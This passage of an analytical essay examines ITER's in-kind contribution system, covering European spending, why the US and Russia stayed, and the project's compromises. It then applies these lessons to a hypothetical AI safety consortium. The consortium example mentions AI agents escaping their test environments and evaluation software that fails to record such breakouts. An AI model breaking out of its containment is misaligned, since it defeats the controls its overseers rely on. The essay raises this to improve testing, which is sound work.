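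The group compromised by giving each partner comprehensive packages of work, which the partner could do itself or buy from others. It also proposed what became the ITER unit of account. Once the design work began, the partners argued for more credit for building or upgrading their own facilities, while the central team wanted to credit only the part that ITER needed. A country that gained a better laboratory could keep using it even if nobody built the reactor.

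*The European Contribution to ITER* (Le Den, Adamsen and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Commission, listed the spending that Europe then planned for 2021 to 2035, which shows how much of a member's spending took the form of components.

| Planned European spending, 2021–2035 | Billions of euros, 2008 prices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in kind | 3.0 | 42% |
| Cash to the central organization | 2.7 | 38% |
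| Administration of Fusion for Energy | 0.8 | 11% |
| Fusion for Energy's other activities | 0.5 | 7% |
| The Commission's own administration | 0.13 | 2% |

Less than half of the money was for contributions in kind, partly because the cash included €1 billion towards operating the machine. Europe also expected to spend about 27 cents on running its agency for every euro of in-kind work. This figure somewhat overstates the cost of the in-kind system, since the agency also manages the joint programme with Japan. However, the six other members have agencies to run as well.

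To show what Europe had received in return, the evaluators added up the contracts and grants that Fusion for Energy had awarded since 2008 and mapped them by where the prime contractors were based. This is a reasonable record of where the agency's money went first, but a poor estimate of economic return. A prime contractor can pass much of the work to suppliers in other countries, and companies would also have won contracts if Europe had spent the same money on something else. A proper estimate would have to compare ITER with that alternative spending.

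Much of the evaluators' other evidence came from people with a stake in the project. They relied heavily on Fusion for Energy's own documents, which they considered reliable because auditors examine the agency closely. They also interviewed 34 people, including staff of the agency and the central organization, and surveyed the agency's 60 board members and 22 industrial liaison officers. Only about 27 board members (45%) and 8 liaison officers (36%) replied, and Le Den and colleagues warned against generalizing from the results. The liaison officers also had a reason to think well of the contracts, because their job is to help companies in their countries find ITER work.

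### Skills and licences

The members duplicated work partly on purpose, despite the cost, because they wanted ITER to build up fusion expertise in every participating country. According to Åberg, this is why several members often make the same component. Russia and China, for example, both make the same kind of magnet coil.

The members also share inventions. Under the ITER treaty (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), a member or company that invents something in its work for ITER can own the rights, but the member must give all the others a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research. A project with a single buyer could have offered the same licences, but in-kind supply also gives the members' teams practical experience that a licence cannot pass on, such as learning why some of their welds failed.

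Russia appears to have gained a factory workshop. Mosregtoday's *Россия остается в проекте ИТЭР, который должен дать энергию как у Солнца* reports that Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, built one in Glazov for its ITER work, with capacity for up to 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. The source is a regional news site, and the capacity figure doesn't show how much the workshop sells. The workshop is a lasting gain only if it has other customers once ITER has all the cable it needs.

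The value of the experience also depends on what a member does with it. Japan's government came to treat ITER as a continuation of its own fusion programme. A National Academies panel found that the United States, unlike its partners, had no national strategy for reaching commercial fusion, and that taking part in ITER would not be enough to get it there, according to Physics Today's *Scientific panel urges US to stay in ITER*. American companies could learn to make excellent magnets but have no domestic buyer for more of them.

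### Why the United States stayed

In the summer of 2014, a Senate appropriations subcommittee ordered the United States to withdraw from ITER, but Congress dropped the order from the final spending law. Physics Today reported that by July 2016, Senate spending bills had ordered withdrawal three years in a row, and that House negotiators had got the money restored in each of the previous two years.

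Domestic spending did little to win over the two senators who led the campaign. In March 2015, according to Physics Today, Dianne Feinstein complained of $1.2 billion spent on a project "in another country that we may never see benefits from". A year later the Department of Energy put the sum at about $1 billion. Most of the planned American contribution was hardware rather than money for France, but she evidently did not regard the contracts for it as a benefit.

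In-kind work in a legislator's state did not guarantee support for ITER. Senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee preferred other projects, even though Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in his state, was testing part of the American contribution. Two of those projects would also have benefited Oak Ridge: an upgrade of its neutron source and a more powerful class of supercomputer. He could therefore seek work for the laboratory without protecting ITER.

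The spending law for fiscal year 2016 required the energy secretary to recommend by 2 May whether the United States should stay in ITER or leave, according to Fusion Power Associates. Later that month, Ernest Moniz recommended staying until the end of fiscal year 2018 and then reconsidering, on the conditions described earlier. His main scientific reason was that ITER remained the best candidate for demonstrating a sustained burning plasma, one heated largely by its own fusion reactions.

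He also had a legal and financial reason. The treaty took effect in 2007 and barred withdrawal for ten years, so members could not yet leave in 2016. Even a member that left later would owe its full contribution to construction. Congress could have refused to pay, but the department warned that other countries would then see the United States as an unreliable partner and might exclude it from later collaborations.

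Leaving would not have saved much either. Ambrose reported that the department estimated withdrawal could cost more than $2 billion. The department put the full American share of construction at $4.65 billion if first plasma came in 2025, of which about $3.65 billion remained to be spent. If the United States had left and paid what it owed, it would have saved at most about $1.65 billion and spent the other $2 billion on a machine it was no longer part of. Nobody had independently checked the $4.65 billion estimate, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate had a fairly large error.

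Reluctance to abandon the project because of money already spent on it (the sunk-cost effect) seems to have played a smaller part, at least in public. Feinstein cited past spending as a reason to stop. But the treaty gave the United States a similar reason to stay, because the country would owe money it had not yet spent even if it left.

The United States had left once before, in 1998, when the partners were still designing the machine and already sharing the work in kind, so in-kind work alone had not been enough to keep it in the project. Åberg attributes the departure mainly to national finances and politics, and notes that the United States had the least invested in tokamaks, the type of reactor ITER uses. In the early 1980s, by a CIA estimate, tokamaks took up about 30% of the US fusion programme, compared with around 80% in Japan, western Europe and the Soviet Union. The comparison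 with 2016 is imperfect, because in 1998 there was no construction treaty and no factory was halfway through building a magnet for the machine. Either the treaty or the unfinished manufacturing work might have kept the United States in the project in 2016.

The Senate committee called for withdrawal again in 2017. That December the National Academies warned that leaving could isolate American scientists and force the country to find its own way of studying burning plasmas, according to Fusion Power Associates' *National Academies Releases Fusion Study Interim Report* (2017). The treaty also made it expensive for the United States to leave, but not to fall behind on its contributions. The House meanwhile passed a bill with $63 million for ITER in fiscal year 2018, as AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* reported, though the department's plan had called for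 as much as $275 million in a single year.

### Why Russia stayed

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union suspended Russian participation in its main research programmes, including Euratom's. CERN ended Russia's observer status and said it would start no new collaborations with the country, according to Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*. Euratom and Russia both remain members of ITER. In June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian state research centre, to cooperate on research, training and information exchange. Russia's science minister visited the ITER site with a large delegation the following month.

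According to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, Russia's components include one of the ring-shaped magnet coils, the upper ports of the vacuum vessel, equipment that protects the magnets' power supply, and gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. By the end of 2024, ITER's accounts credited Russia with more hardware than the United States, although the two have the same share of construction. The credits suggest that Russia has kept working on the project, but they don't prove that it has been the more punctual supplier, because they depend partly on which packages fall due first.

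Russia has been free to give notice of withdrawal from ITER since 2017, but it would still have owed its share of construction and would have lost one of its few remaining places in a large scientific project with Europe. In-kind supply probably also made staying easier. Russia still has to pay some cash, but it spends most of its contribution in its own factories, where European financial sanctions have less effect.

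The other members could not vote Russia out. Digi24 and Realtid both report that the project's rules allow a member to leave but do not allow the others to expel one. Changing this would require a treaty amendment, which every party, including Russia, would have to ratify.

Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, rejects this as an excuse. In an argument summarized in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), she calls ITER a sanctions exception that favours an aggressor. She says it gives Russia access to advanced technology, some with possible military uses, while the organization's legal immunities weaken enforcement. In her view, CERN's example proves that the obstacle is a lack of political will, not the law.

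CERN is a weaker precedent than Lapenko suggests, because Russia was only an observer there and CERN could end that status without Russia's consent. But she is right that Europe had choices. Under the ITER treaty, no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology in breach of its own export controls, so European governments could have restricted what Russia received without expelling it. The treaty's membership rules also did not require a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute. Lapenko gives no figures for her further claim that Russia has strengthened its position as a supplier since the invasion.

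In-kind supply explains more here than in the American case. If Russia had contributed only cash, the other six members could have replaced its one-eleventh share by each paying about a tenth more. To replace its components, they would have had to find and qualify new factories, then wait for the parts. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) describes the result as a dilemma for Brussels, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority while relying on Russian expertise. Several members of the European Parliament have asked whether the Union plans to phase out that reliance.

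ITER has kept working through a war that broke most of Europe's other scientific ties with Russia, and some people will count Russia's continued membership as a success. But the dependence on Russia's in-kind contributions that protected the project also kept the other governments paying for it from deciding whether Russia should remain a member.

### Little leverage over a late supplier

The members had experience of a partner that couldn't meet its commitments. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia struggled to complete its share of the design tasks and to provide staff. The partners had agreed on a guideline for inadequate performance, but they worked around the problem instead. Åberg thinks they could do this because the scientists had known and trusted one another for years. That trust was an advantage of a small fusion community, and it may not help when a parliament cuts a budget.

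When American funding fell short, the central organization had few options. Physics Today reported that giving the American components to other members was not feasible because qualifying a company to build them often takes years. Laban Coblentz of the central organization said he was hopeful that the United States would meet its commitments that year.

The central organization has the formal right to end a procurement arrangement and buy the component at the agency's expense, but the new factory would also need years to qualify. A single buyer that changed suppliers halfway through would face the same delay, but it could have written penalties for lateness into the original contract or kept a second company qualified for the most urgent parts. A director-general dealing with a government's own agency could do little of this without that government's agreement.

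A member could put pressure on the project much more easily. In April 2014 Feinstein threatened to remove ITER's funding and told Moniz that this might be a chance "to experience the power of the purse". Deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman assured her that the department had bluntly told ITER to act on every recommendation of the 2013 assessment. Physics Today described the reforms that followed as a response to both the assessment and pressure from Congress. Bigot noted in testimony to the House Science Committee (*ITER Progress Report*, 2016) that Robert Iotti had become the Council's chair on an American recommendation.

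The United States, with a 9% share, had helped to force reforms that earlier assessments had failed to bring about. The other members benefited, but they had no comparable threat to use when the United States fell behind.

### Could the members have made a better bargain?

Åberg makes the most careful case for the arrangement, although she doesn't claim it was efficient. She argues that the early partners had to preserve reciprocity, a rough balance between what each put in and got out. A partner that didn't see a fair return could leave, so the negotiators accepted technical compromises that engineers would not have chosen. Gyung-Su Lee, by then one of ITER's deputy directors-general, told her that the choice was to build ITER this way or not at all: "Either one is not very good, but the worst is not doing it."

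Her best example is the location of the design team. In 1991 Germany, Japan and the United States all offered to host it, and none would give way. A task force concluded that a single site would be best, and its list of disadvantages for a divided team was twice as long as its list of advantages. The partners still split the team among all three sites and made Moscow the formal seat of the Council. Paul-Henri Rebut, the first director of the design phase, stepped down in 1994 after conflicts with the Council. He later said that the search for compromise had often overridden the needs of the project.

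This evidence supports the general claim that governments would not join without a fair return. It is weaker evidence that ITER had to divide the work as it did. The 1989 working group had proposed comprehensive packages, and one member could have built the whole vacuum vessel while the others built whole systems of comparable value. The members could also have set up a larger common fund, as the linear collider's planners later recommended. Akko Maas, ITER's knowledge management officer, told Åberg that any scientist or safety expert would want the vessel "fabricated by one single entity". Perhaps no member would have accepted that, but Åberg's history doesn't show that anyone tested it. Several of her sources also worked for ITER and had to live with the compromise, so they may prefer to think it was unavoidable.

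Bigot criticized the political compromises behind the project but accepted that it needed some of them. In 2015 he complained that dividing the work on the vessel was costing tens of millions of euros. He later spoke to Åberg about a different compromise, the decision to put Europe's domestic agency in Barcelona rather than beside the reactor. The agency was Spain's compensation after Europe chose the French site over a Spanish one. Bigot called this a "wrong decision from the point of view of technical matter", but said there had been no other way to keep the project moving.

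The timing of the costs and benefits helps reconcile these views. The seven members got the main political benefit of their compromise in 2006, when they signed the treaty. The costs came later, each time engineers had to change a part or make two factories' work fit together, and they fell mostly on people who had not negotiated the compromise.

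## What would these problems look like in an AI safety consortium?

AI safety research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems reliable and hard to misuse. Governments already share some of this work, and several proposals for larger efforts name ITER as a model. If members of a consortium supplied researchers, computers and software instead of money, they could easily repeat ITER's arguments over who pays for a change. Those arguments would probably do less damage, because software is easier to change than a vessel sector.

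### What governments share in 2026

The closest thing to a joint government project in AI safety is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the United Kingdom coordinates it.

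The members have run three joint tests of AI models. The one published in February 2025 examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency. The third, in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The AI Security Institute names nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

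Members contribute to these exercises in kind, because their own institutes and national laboratories do the work. The network doesn't appear to have a common fund for testing.

The UK-led Alignment Project relies more on cash. It funds research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and now has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute. Its other backers include Canadian and Australian government institutes, charitable funders, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). In 2025 it awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

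Some of the support is in kind. At the launch, the British government announced up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from AWS, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also provide computing. The AI Security Institute also provides grant holders with expert researchers' time. It is unclear how much of the £27 million is cash. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, so a contributing government apparently has no guaranteed share of the work for its own laboratories.

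A "CERN for AI" would be much larger, but people use the phrase for different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces it to CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, and describes three versions. The first would train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The second would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy, and the third, a "CERN for AI Safety", would work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The mathematician Koukoulopoulos used the phrase in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (September 2026), where he called on scientists to organize a response to AI's effect on research.

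*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed European plan for an institution that would do safety research and also build its own frontier systems. It estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The funding would come mainly from core contributions by the European Union, member countries and companies, apparently in cash.

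The projects that European governments have started or agreed are smaller. The European Commission's version is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which links existing facilities instead of building a central laboratory. Its core is €107 million of research grants, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. Two EU programmes fund it, and it was still in a pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). European countries have also agreed to set up a public-private laboratory for frontier models. It will start with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports. The laboratory's main purpose is to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers,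 not to make AI safer.

### ITER as a model

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and CERN. It would have large computing resources, its own engineers, and access to models through agreements with the companies that develop them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) mentions both organizations as templates for joint safety research. Both papers warn that such a project could spread dangerous technology and draw safety work away from the leading companies, but neither mentions ITER's delays in that discussion. A campaign proposal, *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, also lists ITER among its inspirations and asks for an endowment of at least $15 billion.

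Chatham House, a British think tank, comes closer to treating projects like ITER as a warning. Its assessment of a CERN for AI notes that big scientific collaborations often have long timelines and cost overruns, and that the new body might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. But its example is the Large Hadron Collider, and it doesn't discuss what happens when members contribute components instead of money.

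Some of these bodies are more exposed to ITER's problems than others. The Alignment Project funds separate pieces of research, so a late grant holder in one country rarely delays another. Joint tests are more exposed because several institutes have to produce results that can be compared. A consortium that built one shared testing system, or trained one model, would be even more exposed.

### What members would contribute

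In a safety consortium, in-kind contributions would be computing time, access to AI models, seconded researchers, data, and evaluation software (which gives a model tasks and scores the results). These would be hard to value. A company that donates computing credits probably counts them at the price it charges customers, which is more than it spends to supply them. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so a member that owes a fixed number of processor-hours could save money by delivering them late.

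Access to models would cause more trouble than computing power. Companies own the newest models, and a government that has only a voluntary agreement with a company can't promise its partners that access will continue. Chatham House doubts that companies' existing commitments to outside researchers will mean much without legal requirements behind them. Governments can also cut off access. According to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that in June the United States had restricted foreign access to the most advanced models, and that in October China had proposed export controls on the parameters that models learn in training.

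Different kinds of safety research need different access to models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that testers can do much of their work through an API, an online connection that lets them send questions to a model without holding a copy. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, but they may not need the latest and most sensitive models. A consortium could therefore plan much of its research around access that companies are less reluctant to give.

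The interfaces would be shared test formats, threat models and security rules. A threat model describes who might attack or misuse a system and what resources they would have. Suppose two institutes test the same agent's ability to commit fraud, but one allows it 50 steps and the other 200. Both follow their own instructions correctly, but nobody can compare their results. The European and Korean sectors of ITER's vessel had the same kind of problem.

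Security rules can conflict as well. If one member's law forbids sending hazardous test data abroad, and another member can run its models only on computers in its own country, the two can't do the test together, even if their researchers want to. Someone has to check for such conflicts before both members spend a year preparing.

### A change that costs 40 staff-months

In a hypothetical consortium, five members agree to work together for two years. They count contributions in units, each worth a month of one researcher's work. Each member owes 200 units, for a total of 1,000, and contributes 90% of its share in kind. That means each supplies work, computing or model access worth 180 units and pays cash worth 20. The 100 units of cash fund a central team of about four people.

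Member A supplies the shared evaluation, a set of tasks for AI agents and the software that scores them. The other four members use it to test different models. After nine months, they discover that the software records only whether an agent finished its task. An agent that finished by breaking out of the test's restrictions gets the same score as one that finished within them. This worry is realistic, since von der Leyen cited cases in September 2026 of agents escaping the environments built to contain them (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026).

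The software has to log every action, and Member A needs 40 staff-months to rewrite it. Until somebody orders the rewrite, the members waste 15 units of work a month, or 3 units each, on results they will have to discard.

Under ITER's rules before 2015, the central team could request the rewrite but not order it. Member A would receive 180 units of credit whether or not it agreed, so it would have to pay for the 40-unit rewrite from its own budget. Each month of delay would cost it only 3 units, so refusing would be cheaper than agreeing for the first 13 months. For the consortium as a whole, the delay would cost more than the rewrite within three months. If Member A gave in at the next council meeting, six months later, the delay would have cost the members 90 units.

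ITER's 2015 reforms added a reserve fund and a board on which the agencies' heads sat with the director-general. If the consortium's reserve equalled 3% of the in-kind contributions, it would hold 27 units, too little for the 40-unit rewrite. At 5% it would hold 45, which would cover the rewrite but leave only 5 units for the remaining 15 months. Because all the members would have contributed equally to the reserve, each, including Member A, would bear 8 of the 40 units. If the consortium's board agreed to the rewrite within a month, the members would waste 15 units instead of 90.

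Member A's representative could still refuse, in which case the dispute would go to the council as before. Even with money from the reserve, Member A would need time to find engineers who understand the software, either by taking them off other work or by hiring new ones.

A common fund and a single technical lead would change who controls the work. Suppose the fund holds 200 units, or 20% of the resources, which is the minimum that the linear collider's planners recommended. The central team uses part of it to buy the evaluation software from Member A's institute under an ordinary contract. The technical lead can then order the rewrite within a week and pay for it from the fund. Member A again bears 8 units of the cost, but its government no longer has to approve the rewrite. The technical lead now has to give up something else worth 40 units, though.

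| Invented rules | Who approves the change | Cost to Member A | Cost to each other member | Wait for approval | Work wasted while waiting | Rewrite plus wasted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER before 2015 | Council, unanimously | 40 | 0 | 6 months | 90 | 130 |
| ITER after 2015, with a 5% reserve | Board | 8 | 8 | 1 month | 15 | 55 |
| 20% common fund and one technical lead | Technical lead | 8 | 8 | 1 week | About 4 | About 44 |

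The two columns for members' costs show only the price of the rewrite. The table also leaves out the time the rewrite takes, which would be the same under all three sets of rules.

With these numbers, moving from the first set of rules to the second, which adds the reserve and the board, saves 75 units. Adding a common fund and a technical lead saves only another 11, but they matter much more if the board can't agree and the dispute has to wait for the council.

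A fast decision can also be wrong. If the rewrite turned out to be unnecessary, the technical lead would have wasted 40 units that a slower body might have saved. Even if the old, unanimous council would have stopped every unnecessary change, the technical lead would still do better on average as long as about a third of the changes were worth making. To match a board that decided in a month and never made a mistake, the lead would have to be right nearly four times out of five. No real board would be that reliable, but the comparison suggests that a technical lead should consult the members when a few weeks' delay would do little harm.

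### Rules for such a consortium

ITER's experience suggests giving one technical lead the final decision on a short written list of interfaces: the test formats, the threat models and the security rules for shared material. Members would still decide how to do the research in their own packages. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects*, an essay on ITER's recovery, explains that these interfaces need central control because they are "many-to-many", so a change to one system can affect many others. The essay also recommends leaving spare room in a design for surprises. In the invented consortium, this could have meant software that recorded every action from the start, before anyone had a use for the logs.

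This would give the members less flexibility. A national institute might need a different test to satisfy its own government and would have to run it alongside the shared one. Somebody would also have to write the extra code and store the extra data that spare capacity requires. If the technical lead chooses a poor threat model, every member will test for the wrong danger.

The reserve should probably be proportionally larger than ITER's. At 10% of in-kind contributions, the invented consortium would have 90 units, enough for two rewrites. Some of the reserve should be researchers and computing time that members haven't yet assigned, because cash alone can't replace a busy engineer. But these people and computers may sit idle while other research needs them. Les Rencontres Économiques warns that too much contingency makes an organization complacent. Members would also have a reason to exaggerate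 the cost of a change, so someone outside the institute doing the work should check the estimate.

Voting rules need as much attention as money, because majority voting does little good if the council avoids using it, as ITER's did. At CERN, according to Chatham House, each member state has one vote and a simple majority decides. A consortium could go further and let routine proposals pass automatically after, say, 14 days unless three of the five members object. Members would then need to act only to block a proposal. But a government with a small staff could miss an important proposal, and a government that kept losing votes might stop supplying computers.

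Letting members vote on fewer things could also reduce delay. Forethought, a research organization, applies this idea to a much more ambitious project, which would develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It models the project on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project from day to day, while its partners would have real influence over a few decisions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project but lists bureaucracy and worse decision-making among its main concerns. Members of a safety consortium might vote only on the budget, new members, security levels and the release of dangerous findings. Most members would then have little say in the daily choices that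 shape the research, and some governments may not think membership on those terms is worth the money.

The consortium should employ its senior staff directly and pay them from the common fund, and nationality should not determine who gets a post. This would avoid the conflict of interest that ITER's early deputy directors-general faced. But a member that contributes money may lose interest if none of its nationals hold senior posts. Staff also need a way to report problems to someone outside their own management, which ITER's staff seem to have lacked.

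Recruitment would be harder than at ITER because AI companies pay well and have the newest models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests offering safety researchers at these companies dual appointments or advisory roles. That would bring in people who know the systems, but it could recreate ITER's problem of divided loyalties, with researchers tied to a company instead of a government. A researcher with a dual appointment should therefore not decide which of their company's models to test or whether to publish the results.

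ITER's treaty already required independent reviews, so a consortium would need stronger rules about what happens after a review. It could require a review every year, published within two months with the members' reply to each recommendation. The reviewers, not the council, would decide which passages to withhold for security. Similarly, Petropoulos and colleagues propose that two independent expert boards check the work of their CERN for AI and give public feedback. But employees may speak less freely to reviewers if they expect to recognize themselves in the published report, and a company may refuse access to its models if the report could embarrass it.

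Exit terms matter because a member might have to leave against its will. New export controls could forbid it to share a model, or a company could suddenly withdraw access. A departing member should leave behind working copies of its software and data, with a licence to use them, and pay its cash share to the end of the budget year. It should also delete any sensitive material it received. The consortium should avoid making a whole package depend on one company's model, even if that means paying for access to two. Members should also be able to suspend another member by a large majority vote, a power ITER's members lack.

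Members are less committed when they can leave easily, though. ITER's ten-year bar on withdrawal probably helped keep the United States in. A two-year research project can't sensibly copy that rule, but its members could agree to give six months' notice. The remaining members would still have to make up the missing contribution, and the example's reserve would cover little of it if the departing member owed 200 units.

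### Where the comparison breaks down

Research is much easier to divide and revise than a reactor. If an institute produces a bad set of test questions, others can discard it and write new ones, whereas fixing a reactor can mean lifting a thousand-tonne module out of a pit. Computing is also easier to expand, because a data centre consists of many similar processors and servers. Chatham House expects this to allow much faster growth than in earlier scientific megaprojects, although it notes that specialized chips are in short supply.

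Duplication added little to ITER's vessel, but it can be useful in research. If two institutes independently test the same model and get the same answer, others have more reason to trust that answer. If they get different answers, the result may depend on how each institute ran the test. A consortium that eliminated all duplication to save money would lose this check. It would do better to duplicate the most important tests and share the software that everybody needs.

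But success is harder to judge in safety research than at ITER. Engineers will be able to check ITER's heat output against its target, while no comparable number would show that an AI system is safe. Chatham House argues that safety also involves values and social effects, that purely technical tests are limited, and that some risks will appear only once people use a system. Members could therefore disagree about the consortium's goals as well as its methods. A technical lead can settle the format of a test, but not whether governments should worry more about fraud or cyberattacks.

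Contributions to an AI safety consortium could also be easier to copy than ITER's. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy the model, whereas receiving a magnet coil doesn't by itself enable a country to make another. More members could bring more money and expertise, but also more places from which a model could leak. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends careful limits on membership and strong information security for this reason. The consortium couldn't safely share everything its members learn as freely as ITER's members share their inventions.

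The strongest objection to copying ITER's treaty is that it would take too long. ITER's negotiators took five years to get from first talks to signature. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observed in 2023 that AI models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A treaty that listed each member's components would risk specifying tests for systems nobody used any more. The international network took a lighter approach and held its three joint tests within about nine months. Its members avoided a long negotiation but probably also gave up the power to make anyone contribute. For a first project, a two-year agreement among existing institutes would be easier to correct than a treaty.

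Companies also do much of the relevant research themselves. Both Chatham House and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raise the concern that a separate consortium might move safety experts away from the people building the systems. A safety consortium would always be studying systems that others were building and changing. ITER does not have this problem on the same scale, because it was designed as the place where its members would do their largest fusion experiment.

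A distributed network might avoid this by leaving researchers where they are, but it would limit what they could do together. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that a network alone can't both do basic research and apply it at scale. Some problems, such as managing the training of a frontier model, need people working together in one place. The think tank, which also published Petropoulos and colleagues' plan, is promoting a laboratory where they could do so, which gives it a reason to stress the limits of a network. Its argument is more convincing for training large models than for writing tests, which the existing network already does across borders.

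The main obstacles to AI safety may also be enforcement and political will, rather than a lack of research. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. It says the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI would be a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. It recommends an international treaty that bans the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the essay is right, even a perfectly managed consortium could produce excellent tests that companies were free to ignore. But inspectors would need reliable tests, and governments could develop those together while they negotiated the treaty.
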